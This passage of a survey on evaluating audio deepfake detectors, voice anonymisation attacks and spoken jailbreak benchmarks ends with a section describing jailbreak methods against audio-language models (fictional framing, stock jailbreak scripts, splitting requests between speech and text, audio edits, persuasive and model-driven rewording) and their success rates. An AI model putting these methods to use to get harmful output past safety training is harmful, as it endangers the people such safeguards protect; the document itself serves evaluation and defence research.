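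The 2018 paper points out that nobody can determine the actual share of spoofing attacks, since a bank that could count them would already be able to detect them. It therefore uses values it calls "arbitrary but reasonable" for an imaginary bank, including a cost ratio of ten to one. ASVspoof 5 used the same ratio and a 5% share of spoofs for its stand-alone detectors, although that track was about fabricated recordings posted on social media to defame someone. It's hard to see why a platform's losses from a fake that spreads to millions of people should match those of a bank that lets one fraudster into an account.

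Evaluators can publish the detectors' scores, or the cost across a range of assumptions, as Wang and colleagues did for T45 and T27, so that buyers can apply their own figures. Publishing only the detectors' decisions doesn't allow this, because buyers can't change the threshold afterwards. Testers of multimodal models usually have no scores to publish, but they can report attack success and false refusals separately and state the weights used in any combined figure.

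## ASVspoof 2021 to RADAR 2026: compression, transmission and new datasets

Speech has usually been processed before it reaches a detector. A traditional telephone line samples sound 8,000 times a second, which removes everything above 4,000 hertz. Codecs, which compress audio for transmission or storage, discard detail that listeners will hardly miss. A social media site may then compress the recording again. This processing can erase the traces of synthesis that a detector depends on. It also distorts genuine speech, which a detector trained on clean recordings may then classify as synthetic. The logical access recordings of 2015 and 2019 were all clean, so those editions did not test either problem.

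### Telephone lines and real rooms in 2021

For the 2021 edition, Liu and colleagues sent most of the logical access recordings, genuine and spoofed, through real telephone systems. Some calls went over the internet from France to Italy or Singapore. Others started on a mobile phone in Spain and crossed the public network, where the organisers could not choose or identify the codecs. Teams had only the clean 2019 data to train on, although they could compress it themselves. Every condition had the same balance of speakers and attacks, so differences in results between conditions must come from the transmission.

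The winner had an EER of 1.32%, compared with 9.26% for the best baseline. Calls limited to 8,000 samples a second were harder to classify than those with more bandwidth, while the length of the route made almost no difference. Transmission hurt the detection of some attacks much more than others. For A18, a voice conversion system, the median detection cost among the top ten entries was about 0.4 without transmission and more than 0.8 over the public telephone network.

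The physical access task tested whether detectors trained on simulated rooms would work in real ones. No entry came close to 0.12, the score of a perfect countermeasure (lower is better). The organisers had hidden among the test files some simulated replays, made with acoustic measurements from the same rooms. The leading systems generally did much worse on these than on the real recordings, and four of the top ten scored above 0.99, which makes them practically useless on the simulated replays. Liu and colleagues suggest that the simulation lost details of real recording and playback that help detection. Results on simulated replays can therefore be misleading about how well a detector works in real rooms, even if it was trained on simulated data.

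### Unfamiliar genuine speech

The 2021 deepfake task covered compressed audio of the kind people post online. The organisers used mp3, m4a and ogg compression at various bit rates, and more than 100 spoofing algorithms. They also added recordings from the 2018 and 2020 voice conversion competitions. Teams could practise on a progress subset, which contained only ASVspoof 2019 material. On that subset, 23 of 33 systems had EERs below 10% and the best was below 1%, but every system was above 15% on the evaluation set.

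Compression had only a modest effect, which left the new attacks and the new genuine speech as possible causes. Liu and colleagues separated the two by pairing genuine speech from one source with spoofed speech from another. These are the EERs, in percent, for the winner and the best baseline:

| Genuine speech from | Spoofed speech from | Winner (T23) | Baseline (B04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | All sources | 15.63 | 22.38 |
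| 2018 competition | All sources | 23.39 | 34.44 |
| 2020 competition | All sources | 16.98 | 31.48 |
| ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2019 | 0.33 | 6.21 |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 2018 and 2020 competitions | 0.60 | 3.09 |

The winner detected the new attacks almost perfectly when the genuine speech came from a familiar source. Its errors came from giving low scores to genuine speech from unfamiliar sources. A bank using this kind of detector would lock out real customers, and a test that varied only the attacks would not reveal this problem.

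Silence may be part of the reason. The proportion of non-speech alone separated genuine 2019 speech from genuine 2018 speech with an EER of 11.90%, but it barely separated the 2018 recordings from those of 2020 (43.14%). The detectors may have learned to associate genuine speech with the pauses typical of the 2019 data.

This analysis took time. In their first summary of the competition, Liu and colleagues had called the overall results "extremely encouraging".

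### A codec that leaves the traces of a synthesiser

ASVspoof 5 applied eleven kinds of processing to its evaluation recordings and none to its training data. One kind was Encodec, a neural codec, in which one network converts the sound into a short series of codes and a second network generates a new waveform from them. Ordinary codecs compress the waveform by fixed rules instead.

Wang and colleagues report that Encodec was the hardest condition, both alone and combined with mp3. Ordinary codecs at telephone bandwidth were the next hardest, followed by those with wider bandwidth. Under the closed rules, the winner's minimum cost on Encodec recordings was 0.35 and the runner-up's was 0.55. Under the open rules, the three best systems were below 0.2 on Encodec, but the median for the better half of entries was 0.26, compared with less than 0.2 for the other codecs.

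The second network in a neural codec does much the same job as the last stage of a speech synthesiser, so it can leave similar traces. Some participants therefore questioned what counts as spoofed. The organisers had defined spoofed speech by its origin in text-to-speech or voice conversion, so a real person's sentence stayed bona fide after passing through Encodec. *CodecFake* (2024) instead creates its fake recordings by running real speech through 15 neural codec models, to train detectors against synthesisers that use such codecs.

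Either definition can be reasonable, but each has a drawback. If telephone companies adopted neural codecs, a detector trained on the CodecFake labels could reject every honest caller. A detector that has learned to ignore codec traces loses evidence that would help it detect speech from a synthesiser built on the same codec. Wang and colleagues conclude that traces of artificial waveform generation may no longer be a reliable sign of spoofing, and that the definition needs more discussion.

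Competitions also label replayed speech differently. *AT-ADD* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the plan for a more recent competition, still labels genuine speech "real" after it has been replayed through a loudspeaker, whereas ASVspoof's physical access tasks treat replay as an attack. The first definition works for a newsroom checking whether a politician said something, but a bank verifying a caller's identity needs the second. Anyone who merges datasets or compares results across them first has to check that the labels mean the same thing.

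### Pretrained models and overlapping data

Large pretrained speech models account for much of the recent progress. These models learn from huge collections of unlabelled recordings, often by predicting hidden parts of them. Developers then add a small classifier and train the combination on labelled genuine and spoofed speech. After the 2021 competition, a detector of this type achieved an EER of 2.85% on the deepfake task, compared with the winner's 15.64%. It would have been ineligible to compete because the rules prohibited outside speech data.

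ASVspoof 5 allowed such models in its open condition. Team T45 entered both conditions, and Wang and colleagues report its EER as 14.33% in the closed condition and 2.59% in the open one. Pretraining may not explain the whole difference, since the open entry also combined six detectors instead of four and used more varied training data. Team T47 came second in the closed condition with an EER of 9.18%. Its open entry used no pretrained model and had the same EER, but came 26th of 34.

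Even ASVspoof 5's open rules banned pretrained models whose training data overlapped with the test data. If a model had been trained on the test's genuine recordings but none of the spoofed ones, it could represent the genuine recordings slightly differently, and the classifier might use that difference to tell the classes apart. Inspecting the audio files would not reveal this shortcut. ASVspoof 5 takes its genuine speech from the same source of public audiobooks as LibriSpeech, a standard collection for training speech models, so the organisers removed all LibriSpeech speakers from the evaluation set.

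Wang and colleagues accept that comparisons between systems with different pretrained models are still unfair, but point out that real attackers and defenders will probably use the same public data. This fits a fake speech by a politician, whose recordings are widely available. It fits a telephone bank less well, because a customer's call is new speech that no model has been trained on.

### Leading detectors on other datasets

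After the competition, the organisers invited the five leading teams in the open condition to run their detectors on other data. Four agreed, but T45, the winner, was not among them. Each test set had 3,000 genuine and 3,000 spoofed recordings. These are the EERs, in percent:

| Test set | T23 | T27 | T36 | T43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 4.23 | 3.30 | 3.37 | 4.33 |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 12.3 | 10.40 | 10.8 | 10.6 |
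| ASVspoof 2019, logical access | 16.73 | 17.33 | 16.27 | 26.63 |
| ASVspoof 2021, logical access | 13.13 | 18.7 | 15.73 | 25.57 |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 14.87 | 10.63 | 11.57 | 14.2 |
| In-the-Wild | 10.2 | 13.37 | 14.71 | 6.85 |

Only one result outside the first row is below 10%. Detectors from 2024 had trouble with attacks from 2015, so age doesn't explain the errors. T43 had the best result on In-the-Wild and the worst on both logical access sets, so the ranking of the four systems on one set is a poor predictor of their ranking on another.

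In-the-Wild is a collection of genuine and fake speech by 58 celebrities and politicians, taken from social networks and video sites. It contains about 20.8 hours of genuine speech and 17.2 hours of fakes, according to *Lightweight Resolution-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection via Cross-Scale Attention and Consistency Learning* (2026). *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022), which introduced the collection, reports that detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 often did no better on it than guessing. The best of them still had an EER of about 33% on it after retraining on all the 2019 recordings, including the evaluation set. The 2019 sets differ in speakers and attacks, but all their genuine speech comes from one studio collection, VCTK.

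The recordings in In-the-Wild are closer to what a detector would encounter online, but the results are harder to interpret because the fake and genuine recordings come from different posts and may also differ in microphone, background and compression. Wang and colleagues defend controlled training data because, if the genuine speech is uniform, a detector is more likely to learn the traces of spoofing than accidental differences between sources.

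### Mixing training sets

To find out whether broader training data would help, Wang and colleagues trained one detector, based on a pretrained model, on different combinations of ASVspoof training sets. They tested it on 14 datasets. The table gives EERs, in percent, for some of them:

| Test set | Trained on 2019 | Trained on 5 | 2015 and 5 | 2019 and 5 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-Wild | 10.68 | 2.50 | 2.01 | 2.54 | 3.06 |
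| ASVspoof 2019 | 6.35 | 8.13 | 8.83 | 5.54 | 3.89 |
| ASVspoof 5 | 10.86 | 10.55 | 12.18 | 9.06 | 11.67 |
| ADD 2022, first track | 33.90 | 24.13 | 25.17 | 26.98 | 26.07 |
| Sonar | 33.03 | 25.59 | 15.48 | 26.25 | 25.64 |
| Average of all 14 | 17.04 | 11.74 | 11.03 | 11.52 | 11.74 |
| All 14 pooled | 21.84 | 15.20 | 12.65 | 13.85 | 14.09 |

Mixing datasets helped, but no combination worked on every dataset. Combining ASVspoof 2015 and ASVspoof 5 gave the lowest average EER, and adding the ASVspoof 2019 data raised it slightly. On Sonar, the same addition raised the EER from 15.48% to 25.64%. The pooled EERs are higher than the averages because they use one threshold for all 14 datasets.

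Comparing the two experiments gives the most surprising result. When trained on ASVspoof 5 alone, this detector had an EER of 10.55% on ASVspoof 5, about three times that of the competition entries. But its EER on In-the-Wild was 2.50%, compared with 6.85% to 14.71% for the four entries, and it also did better than all of them on the 2019 and 2021 data. The comparison is only approximate because the test sets were larger this time, but it suggests that some of what the leading teams did to improve their ASVspoof 5 results helped only on that dataset, or even made results worse on others.

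Dao, Matrouf and colleagues (2026) reached a related conclusion in *A Comparison of SSL-Based Feature Extractors and Back-End Classifiers for Spoofing Detection*, which paired four pretrained models with four classifiers. They report that adding more training data can make detection worse, and attribute this to a bias in ASVspoof 5. However, just eight hours of speech in the target language made detection more robust.

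### RADAR 2026

*RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu et al., 2026) describes a competition about how audio is processed before it reaches a detector. The evaluation set has 102,726 recordings in English, Singapore English, Mandarin, Taiwanese Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese. Ten text-to-speech systems, five of them commercial, produced the fakes. Software then ran every recording through a series of alterations, each applied with its own probability. For example, a recording had a 75% chance of losing some of its opening and closing silence and a 50% chance of being compressed by one of three codecs. Other steps added music, echoes or gaps like those in a bad connection.

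Teams first worked on English recordings with milder processing. For the final evaluation, the organisers told them to expect four languages but did not mention the regional varieties. The best systems did well:

| Team | EER, English phase | EER, final evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4.63% | 5.10% |
| A | 1.27% | 5.67% |
| J | 16.03% | 8.04% |
| B | 4.46% | 9.05% |
| Baseline | 37.71% | 42.6% |

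Team J rose from tenth place to third. The baseline, a pretrained model combined with AASIST and trained on ASVspoof 2019, was only slightly better than guessing here, although the same design had performed very well on the 2021 data.

The proportion of fakes varied by language, from 32% in Taiwanese Mandarin to 66% in Singapore English. Language is not much of a shortcut, since a classifier that knew only the language would have an EER of about 45%. Luong and colleagues have not yet published results by language or type of processing, so it is unclear which of them caused the remaining errors. They acknowledge that simulated processing may not match what real platforms do, and the hidden replay test from 2021 shows that this is a serious limitation. They also kept the original label on every genuine recording, however heavily the software had altered it.

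RADAR had looser rules than ASVspoof 5 on overlap between training and evaluation data. The rules in *Robust Audio Deepfake Recognition under Media Transformations* (2026) explicitly permit several well-known training sets "even if partial overlap may exist". About half of the genuine evaluation speech came from Common Voice, a public collection. Luong and colleagues expected many teams to have used it already, which is partly why they added other sources. Separate miss rates for Common Voice and the less familiar sources would give some idea of how much familiarity helped.

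### AT-ADD 2026

The speech track of AT-ADD tested detectors on fakes from 26 methods absent from the training data. The genuine speech included recordings from smart glasses, phones and cars, and the organisers changed the speed, volume or sampling rate of about a fifth of it. The "closed" rules, defined differently from those in ASVspoof 5, limited teams to the official labelled data but let them build on general pretrained models.

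Xie and colleagues report these Macro-F1 scores (in percent) for the top five teams. The progress subset was a 20% sample of the evaluation set.

| Team | Progress subset | Full evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| WaveShield | 84.54 | 90.71 |
| Fosafer | 85.31 | 86.67 |
| sonomsl | 86.25 | 86.63 |
| ThreeTO | 83.61 | 83.79 |
| NKU-HLT | 84.20 | 83.68 |

WaveShield won easily, although it ranked only third of these five on the progress subset. Its six-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance, since the subset had 29,269 recordings and the same mix of conditions, and no other team's score changed by more than 1.4 points. WaveShield probably submitted a better system at the end. Still, the progress ranking was a poor guide to the winner. The 0.04-point gap between second and third place is too small to mean much.

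Scores on the development data were an even worse guide to performance on the evaluation set. Xie and colleagues report that their strongest baseline scored 99.70% on the development data and 76.73% on the evaluation set. They also trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a general multimodal model, as a detector. Its score fell from 95.93% to 68.64%, so broad pretraining on sound, images and text did not make it more robust than a specialised system.

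The leading systems' errors were concentrated on a few kinds of fakes. On average, the top five caught only 72.84% of those made with BigVGAN, a neural network that generates waveforms, and between 83% and 87% of replayed fakes. One of the easiest attacks to detect in ASVspoof 5 also used BigVGAN. It may have been easier because it generated whole sentences from text, whereas AT-ADD also counts real speech as fake if a network has regenerated its waveform. If AT-ADD's BigVGAN recordings were regenerated real speech, they contained far fewer traces of synthesis, and ASVspoof 5 would probably have labelled them bona fide.

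### What one dataset can establish

A single dataset can show that one detector is better than another on its recordings. It can also show how much one factor matters if its designers balance everything else, as in the 2021 telephone test. It can't prove that a detector works everywhere, although a bad result is enough to disprove that claim.

Making the dataset larger doesn't solve this. The main ASVspoof 5 evaluation set has about 680,000 recordings, enough to measure error rates on that kind of speech very precisely, but for measuring how errors vary between sources of speech, it is close to a single observation. With 3,000 recordings per class, an EER of 10% has a sampling error of roughly one percentage point, yet T43's EER ranged from 4.33% to 26.63% across the six test sets. A tester limited to a fixed number of recordings will usually learn more by using more sources and taking fewer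 recordings from each.

The sources should also vary for both classes. Liu and colleagues could explain the 2021 deepfake results only because they were able to combine old genuine speech with new attacks. For a multimodal model, the equivalent is to collect harmless photographs and recordings from new sources along with the new attacks, and to report false refusals for each source.

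## Attackers who adapt to the defence: ADD, ASVspoof 5 and VoicePrivacy

When a detector blocks real attackers, they can study it and change their methods. How well they can do this depends on what they know about it. Four levels of knowledge are useful for comparing tests:

| Attacker | What the attacker can use | Competitions |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | Nothing about the defence | ASVspoof 2015 to 2021 |
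| Has a stand-in | A different detector that may share the real one's weaknesses | ASVspoof 5, ADD 2022, ImageCLEF 2026 |
| Can query | Scores or decisions from the real detector | None of those discussed here |
| Fully informed | The real defence itself | ADD 2023 (for one detector), VoicePrivacy 2024 and 2026 |

An attack tuned on one detector may also work on another, which researchers call transfer. An attacker who has only a stand-in for the target detector depends on transfer.

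### Teams against teams in ADD 2022

ADD is a series of competitions in detecting fake audio, organised mainly from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In its "audio fake game", some teams generated Mandarin speech to fool detectors built by other teams. *ADD 2022* (Yi, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes the first edition, in which the generating teams received sentences and a list of speakers to imitate. The organisers also checked that the speech was intelligible and sounded like the intended speaker, so that nobody could win by submitting noise.

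The generators' metric was the deception success rate, which is how often detectors mistook their fake recordings for real ones, as a percentage of all decisions on those recordings. Each detector used the threshold at its own EER. The 14 generating teams averaged 56.1%, with a range of 25.6% to 93.8%.

The detection teams had two rounds. The second test set contained everything in the first plus 4,000 recordings from the generating teams. The final score was 0.4 times the first EER plus 0.6 times the second. The winner's EER rose from 8.6% to 11.1%, and the team with the best first-round EER, 8.3%, finished third.

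Yi and colleagues report that the average EER rose from 20.7% in the first round to 43.1% in the second, but these averages count every missing entry as an EER of 100%, and twelve teams skipped the second round. For the 19 teams that entered both rounds, the average rose only from 13.5% to 16.1%, and three of those teams improved.

Fakes with a 56% success rate raised the average EER by less than three points because they made up only 3.4% of the second test set. If 60,000 of the original recordings were fake and a team used the same detector in both rounds, a rise in the detector's EER from 13.5% to 16.1% would mean that it accepted at least 55% of the new fakes. Pooling the new fakes with older ones hid most of their effect, which a separate false alarm rate for the new fakes would have revealed.

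### A released target in ADD 2023

In the next edition, both sides had two rounds. Yi, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *ADD 2023*, explain that for the second round the organisers also released a detector as a target, a version of RawNet2. A generating team's final score was

0.4 · D₁ + 0.6 · (0.6 · D₂ + 0.4 · D_target),

where D₁ and D₂ are its deception success rates against the other teams' detectors in each round, and D_target is its rate against the released one. These are some of the results, in percent:

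| Team | Teams' detectors, round 1 | Teams' detectors, round 2 | Released detector | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A01 | 37.91 | 49.60 | 49.80 | 44.97 |
| A02 | 37.80 | 27.81 | 77.05 | 43.63 |
| A03 | 43.20 | 51.58 | 23.45 | 41.48 |
| A06 | 38.14 | 36.66 | 9.32 | 30.69 |
| A10 | 30.71 | 17.28 | 0.10 | 18.53 |

A02 fooled the released detector with 77% of its recordings but the other teams' detectors with only 28%. A03's results were nearly the reverse. Anyone who tested only against the released detector would therefore have picked the wrong team as the greatest threat to the other detectors.

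It isn't clear how much the generating teams used their access to the target. *ADD 2023* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a later account, describes the five leading generators as speech synthesisers built from fairly standard parts and mentions no step aimed at a detector. Some of these teams may have been able to attack with full knowledge of the target but not done so.

The detection results suggest that the defenders adapted. Of the 26 teams that entered both rounds, 18 had a lower EER in the second. All three of the organisers' baselines got worse, and the best one's EER rose from 21.71% to 35.61%. If the organisers left the baselines unchanged, the second test was harder and most teams improved anyway. But the attackers may not have caused the extra difficulty. Fakes from the generating teams made up 36% of the fake speech in both rounds, while the genuine speech changed and now included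 17,500 recordings of emotional speech.

### Quality and evasion in ImageCLEF 2026

A generator can sometimes evade detectors at the expense of sounding good, and a fake that nobody would believe is not much of a threat. The audio task at ImageCLEF 2026 built this into its score, as Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection*, explain from a participant's point of view:

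score = quality × (0.7 × evasion of participants' detectors + 0.3 × evasion of organisers' detectors).

Kim and colleagues' team won the generation task with a score of 0.7190 × (0.7 × 0.6142 + 0.3 × 0.5618) = 0.4304. For a second entry, the team built six simple detectors and used them to help choose among candidate recordings. That entry had clearer speech but evaded detection less often, with rates of 0.5690 against the participants' detectors and 0.3812 against the organisers'. Kim and colleagues attribute the lower rates to a mismatch between their own detectors and the official ones. The two entries also differed in how the team generated and processed the speech, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using substitute detectors to help choose recordings.

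The same team's detector caught all of the participants' fakes and scored 0.9522 overall. Kim and colleagues argue from these results that defenders have a structural advantage, since an attacker has to evade every component of a combined detector, while the defender needs only one component to detect the fake. The scores are weak evidence for this. Because of the quality factor, the team's winning generator would have scored only 0.719 even with perfect evasion. Their detector also averages its components' scores, so the rest can outweigh one that flags a fake. And it rejected 11.25% of the genuine recordings that the organisers had held back, which makes its perfect detection rate less impressive.

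Some competitions include both speech generation and spoofing detection but don't test one against the other. The *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Wu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two tracks independent, measures the generated speech for quality and similarity to the speaker, and does not rank the generators. This encourages better speech synthesis but doesn't reveal which generators are hardest to detect.

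### Stand-in detectors in ASVspoof 5

Before ASVspoof 5, the organisers checked only that their attacks fooled a speaker verifier. For ASVspoof 5 they wanted attacks that could fool spoofing detectors too. Wang and colleagues split the source speech into three parts, each with different speakers. One group of contributors built text-to-speech systems from the first part, and the organisers used the output to train surrogates, stand-ins for the detectors and verifiers that a real attacker would face. A second group built attacks from the second part, tested them on the surrogates and adjusted them. The contributors then used the finished attacks to clone the speakers in the third part, which supplied the development and evaluation data.

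The surrogates ran on an online platform. In each round of tuning, a contributor could generate up to 500 recordings and receive error rates and an estimate of speech quality. Wang and colleagues assumed that real attackers cannot reach the defender's own system but can find open-source substitutes. Tuning was optional and the contributors worked independently, so the organisers could not reliably estimate how much tuning had helped each attack.

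Seven of the 16 evaluation attacks were adversarial. In these, the extra processing step was a filter trained to mislead a particular model. Three attacks used Malafide, which targets the countermeasure; three used Malacopula, which targets the speaker verifier; and one (A30) used both.

The people who trained these filters had full access to the models they trained them on, but those models were only stand-ins for the detectors that teams later submitted. Some of the submitted detectors closely resembled the stand-ins. Malafide's target was AASIST, one of the official baselines, and three of the top five closed-condition entries had AASIST components.

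### What the filters did

For five of the seven adversarial attacks, the evaluation set also contains the unfiltered version, so the filter's effect can be measured directly. In the track for stand-alone detectors under closed rules, Wang and colleagues report that Malafide substantially raised the detection cost of A17, a text-to-speech attack, among the better half of entries. Malacopula had less effect in this track, as expected, because there is no verifier to fool.

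Malacopula had a larger effect in the track for complete verification systems. In two comparisons, one of which also involved Malafide, the median a-DCF of the better half of entries rose by more than 0.1. For scale, the winner's a-DCF over all attacks was 0.28. The filter also worked on a verifier it had not been trained on. A25, a voice conversion system, was the least effective attack on the organisers' common verifier, but it became more threatening when combined with Malacopula to make A32.

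Under open rules, detection costs fell for every type of attack, and the gap between adversarial and ordinary attacks became much smaller, although adversarial attacks were still generally harder to detect. Detectors built on large pretrained speech models may be less sensitive to this kind of filtering, or the filters may have suited AASIST and transferred poorly to such different detectors. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody trained a Malafide filter against a detector with a pretrained model.

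Detection cost on A27 and A30, two attacks that include Malacopula, rose for most entries but fell for T32, which won the closed condition. Wang and colleagues do not explain this. T32 used a transformer, a different design from AASIST, and may have detected traces left by the filters. An attack that worsens one detector's results can evidently improve another's, and an average over entries would hide this.

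The hardest attacks to detect were still MaryTTS (A19) under closed rules and YourTTS (A28) under open rules, and neither used an adversarial filter. An attacker may gain less from tuning on a stand-in detector than from happening to choose a method that the real detector handles badly.

### Why prerecorded attacks set no upper limit

The contributors to ASVspoof 5 finished every attack before anyone knew which detectors the teams would submit. The results show how well the detectors handled those recordings, but they don't put an upper limit on how often an attacker who adapts to a particular detector could succeed. A low success rate for prerecorded attacks may only mean that nobody has tried to attack that detector specifically, although a high rate clearly shows a weakness. The same applies to fixed collections of attacks on language and vision models, for which researchers have also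 developed adaptive tests.

Access to the detector can matter even if the attacker invents no new attack. Suppose a detector accepts 2% of spoofed recordings. An attacker with no access has a 2% chance of success on a single call. An attacker who can query the detector in private can make 100 recordings, test them all and use one that passes. If the recordings succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, even though the detector's false alarm rate is still 2%.

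Competitions use fixed recordings to compare detectors fairly. If attackers tuned their recordings to each detector, differences in the results would partly reflect the attackers' skill and how long they spent on each detector.

ASVspoof's format also makes an adaptive test difficult to add afterwards. Teams submit their detectors' scores, so the organisers have no copy of the detectors to attack. They would have to collect working detectors, or at least have the teams keep them available for queries. They would also need to fix the number of queries in advance, because a success rate after ten queries isn't comparable to one after ten thousand.

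### VoicePrivacy trains an attacker for each defence

In VoicePrivacy, a competition series that began in 2020, defenders build anonymisation systems so that people can share recordings without revealing who is speaking. These systems change the voice but should preserve the words and the emotion. The attacker has other recordings of known people and uses a speaker verifier to work out which of them is talking. The EER measures the attacker's errors, so a higher value means better privacy, and at 50% the attacker is guessing.

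The first VoicePrivacy challenge already showed how much the result depends on the attacker's knowledge. *Introducing the VoicePrivacy Initiative* (2020) reports an EER of 47% to 58% for the main baseline, which looks like complete anonymity, when the attacker compared anonymised speech with ordinary recordings of the known speakers. The EER fell to between 26% and 37% when the attacker also passed the known speakers' recordings through the anonymiser. The defence was the same both times, and the attacker had not trained a new model.

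The competition entries followed the same pattern. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021) reports an EER of 3.29% without anonymisation. The best entry raised it to 53.37% against the uninformed attacker. When the attacker anonymised the known recordings too, the highest EER was 37.79%, achieved by a different entry. A buyer who relied on the results against the uninformed attacker would have overestimated the protection and chosen the wrong product.

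By 2024, the evaluators were training the attacker's verifier on the output of each anonymiser. This is a stronger test because the attacker can learn which features of a voice survive that anonymiser. An attacker trained on ordinary speech may fail only because anonymised speech is unfamiliar, and its high EER would then look like good privacy.

A follow-up competition showed that even a trained attacker can be too weak. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2024) invited teams to build attackers against anonymisers from the 2024 edition. The defences were already finished, so this time the attackers moved last. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best attackers had EERs 25% to 44% lower, in relative terms, than the organisers' baseline attacker. An anonymiser with an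 EER of 40% against the baseline would fall to between about 22% and 30%.

*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) adds that all seven anonymisers fell from the top privacy category, for EERs of at least 40%, to the category for EERs of at least 20%. It attributes such inflated initial results to attackers that generalise poorly. The organisers' attacker relied on a standard description of the sound's spectrum, while other studies had found that the timing of speech also reveals a speaker's identity.

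### The 2026 attacker

In response, the 2026 edition uses a much stronger standard attacker, which Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues describe in *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*. It is a version of WavLM pretrained on 94,000 hours of recordings, then trained further on about 9,000 hours of converted voices because most current anonymisers use voice conversion. Each team must use the organisers' scripts to fine-tune this attacker on speech from the team's own anonymiser, and may not change the attacker's design. The team also submits the anonymised speech so that the organisers can check the result.

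The new attacker also has to compare recordings of men with recordings of women, because the anonymiser may have changed the speaker's apparent gender. A second track adds French, Spanish and German to English, with a separately fine-tuned attacker for each language. Miao and colleagues call the attacker "semi-informed" because it can run the anonymiser on any speech but has no access to the anonymiser's choice of artificial voice, which may be random for each recording.

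These results are for the organisers' own baselines on the evaluation data. The word error rate is the share of words that speech recognition software gets wrong.

| System | Track | Attacker's EER | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anonymisation | English | 3.91% | 1.84% |
| B2 | English | 4.71% | 9.96% |
| B5 | English | 21.28% | 4.44% |
| No anonymisation | Four languages | 5.54% | 5.71% |
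| BM1 | Four languages | 2.37% | 10.00% |
| BM3 | Four languages | 40.54% | 21.97% |

B2, which alters the voice with signal processing alone, gives almost no protection against this attacker. Speech from BM1 is easier to trace to the speaker than the original recordings. BM3 protects speakers much better, but speech recognition software then gets more than a fifth of the words wrong.

The competition handles this trade-off by setting minimum EERs of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and ranking the systems that reach each one by how well they preserve the words and the emotion. This prevents a team from winning with speech that is private but unintelligible. But the multilingual track applies the minimum to the average EER over languages, which has the same weakness as ASVspoof's averages over attacks. BM3 meets the 40% minimum with an EER of about 46% or 47% in three languages but only 22.69% in English.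 An English speaker who relied on the 40% category would have much less privacy than expected.

Fixing the attacker's design keeps the comparison between teams fair, but it also lets a team build an anonymiser that works against attackers trained this way but few others. An independent attacker using different methods could expose this weakness. Miao and colleagues have each team in the multilingual track also anonymise some Mandarin and Japanese recordings that do not count towards the ranking. They plan to use these recordings in a future attacker challenge.

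## Spoken attacks on audio-language models: what the benchmarks measure

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model do something its safety training should prevent. When the request is spoken, the attacker can change the words, the sound or both. Benchmarks of spoken jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate, but this rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets and who decides what counts as a success.

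### Eight attacks with unequal numbers of tries

*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 audio-language models on 246 harmful requests read aloud by a synthetic voice. Ten are open models, and the other two are GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as a success. Success rates are percentages of requests, averaged over the 12 models. An attack with several variants counts as successful on a request if any variant succeeds.

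| Attack | Variants per request | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 1 | 17.0 | 21.5 |
| Fictional scenario | 1 | 36.8 | 21.8 |
| Stock jailbreak script | 1 | 33.2 | 22.8 |
| Request split between speech and text | 1 | – | 45.4 |
| Examples placed before the request | 3 | 15.6 | 42.3 |
| Fixed set of audio edits | 18 | – | 54.2 |
| Persuasive rewording | 40 | 86.3 | 90.4 |
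| Random combinations of audio edits | 600 | – | 88.9 |
| Repeated rewriting by another model | up to 30 | – | 96.2 |

The three attacks with the most variants have by far the highest success rates, so the table partly ranks the attacks by how many tries each one gets. Repeated rewriting still seems strong in its own right, since it needed only 4.3 rounds on average to succeed, compared with 12.7 for persuasive rewording and 57.7 for random audio edits.

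Peng and colleagues report that spoken input is generally riskier than typed input. For plain requests, nearly all of the difference comes from one model, LLaMA-Omni, which complied with 9.6% of typed requests and 58.9% of spoken ones. Without it, the averages are 17.7% for typed requests and 18.1% for spoken ones. Two of the attacks worked better when typed. Peng and colleagues also say that SpeechGPT and Spirit LM had lower rates for spoken input because they understood speech poorly, which made them look safer.

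They take the 96.2% as evidence that models are vulnerable to manipulated sound. But that figure comes from a version of the attack in which another model rewrote the words and a synthetic voice read out the result. We can't tell how much the sound contributed without testing the same words in typed form, the control described for VLSBench. A different version, which adds specially optimised sound to the recording, succeeded on 81.2% of requests on average, but they tried it on only three models. The random audio edits are better evidence of a weakness specific to audio, because they don't change the words.

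### Two benchmarks that rank the same models differently

*Jailbreak-AudioBench* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) started from 4,700 harmful questions and applied 20 edits to a synthetic reading of each. The edits change the speed, pitch, volume, accent or emotion of the voice, or add background noise. Llama Guard 3 classified the replies, and a harmful reply counted only if it was longer than 50 words.

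Most single edits made little difference, except on the two SALMONN models. Some edits raised these models' attack success rates on openly harmful questions by more than 20 percentage points, and others lowered the smaller model's rate by more than 20 points. No edit raised GPT-4o-Audio's rate by more than 1.7 points.

Several models appear in both benchmarks. These are their success rates, in percent, on plain spoken requests without any attack (for *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, on the openly harmful questions):

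| Model | JALMBench | Jailbreak-AudioBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.3 | 16.8 |
| VITA-1.5 | 14.6 | 3.7 |
| SpeechGPT | 20.7 | 14.1 |

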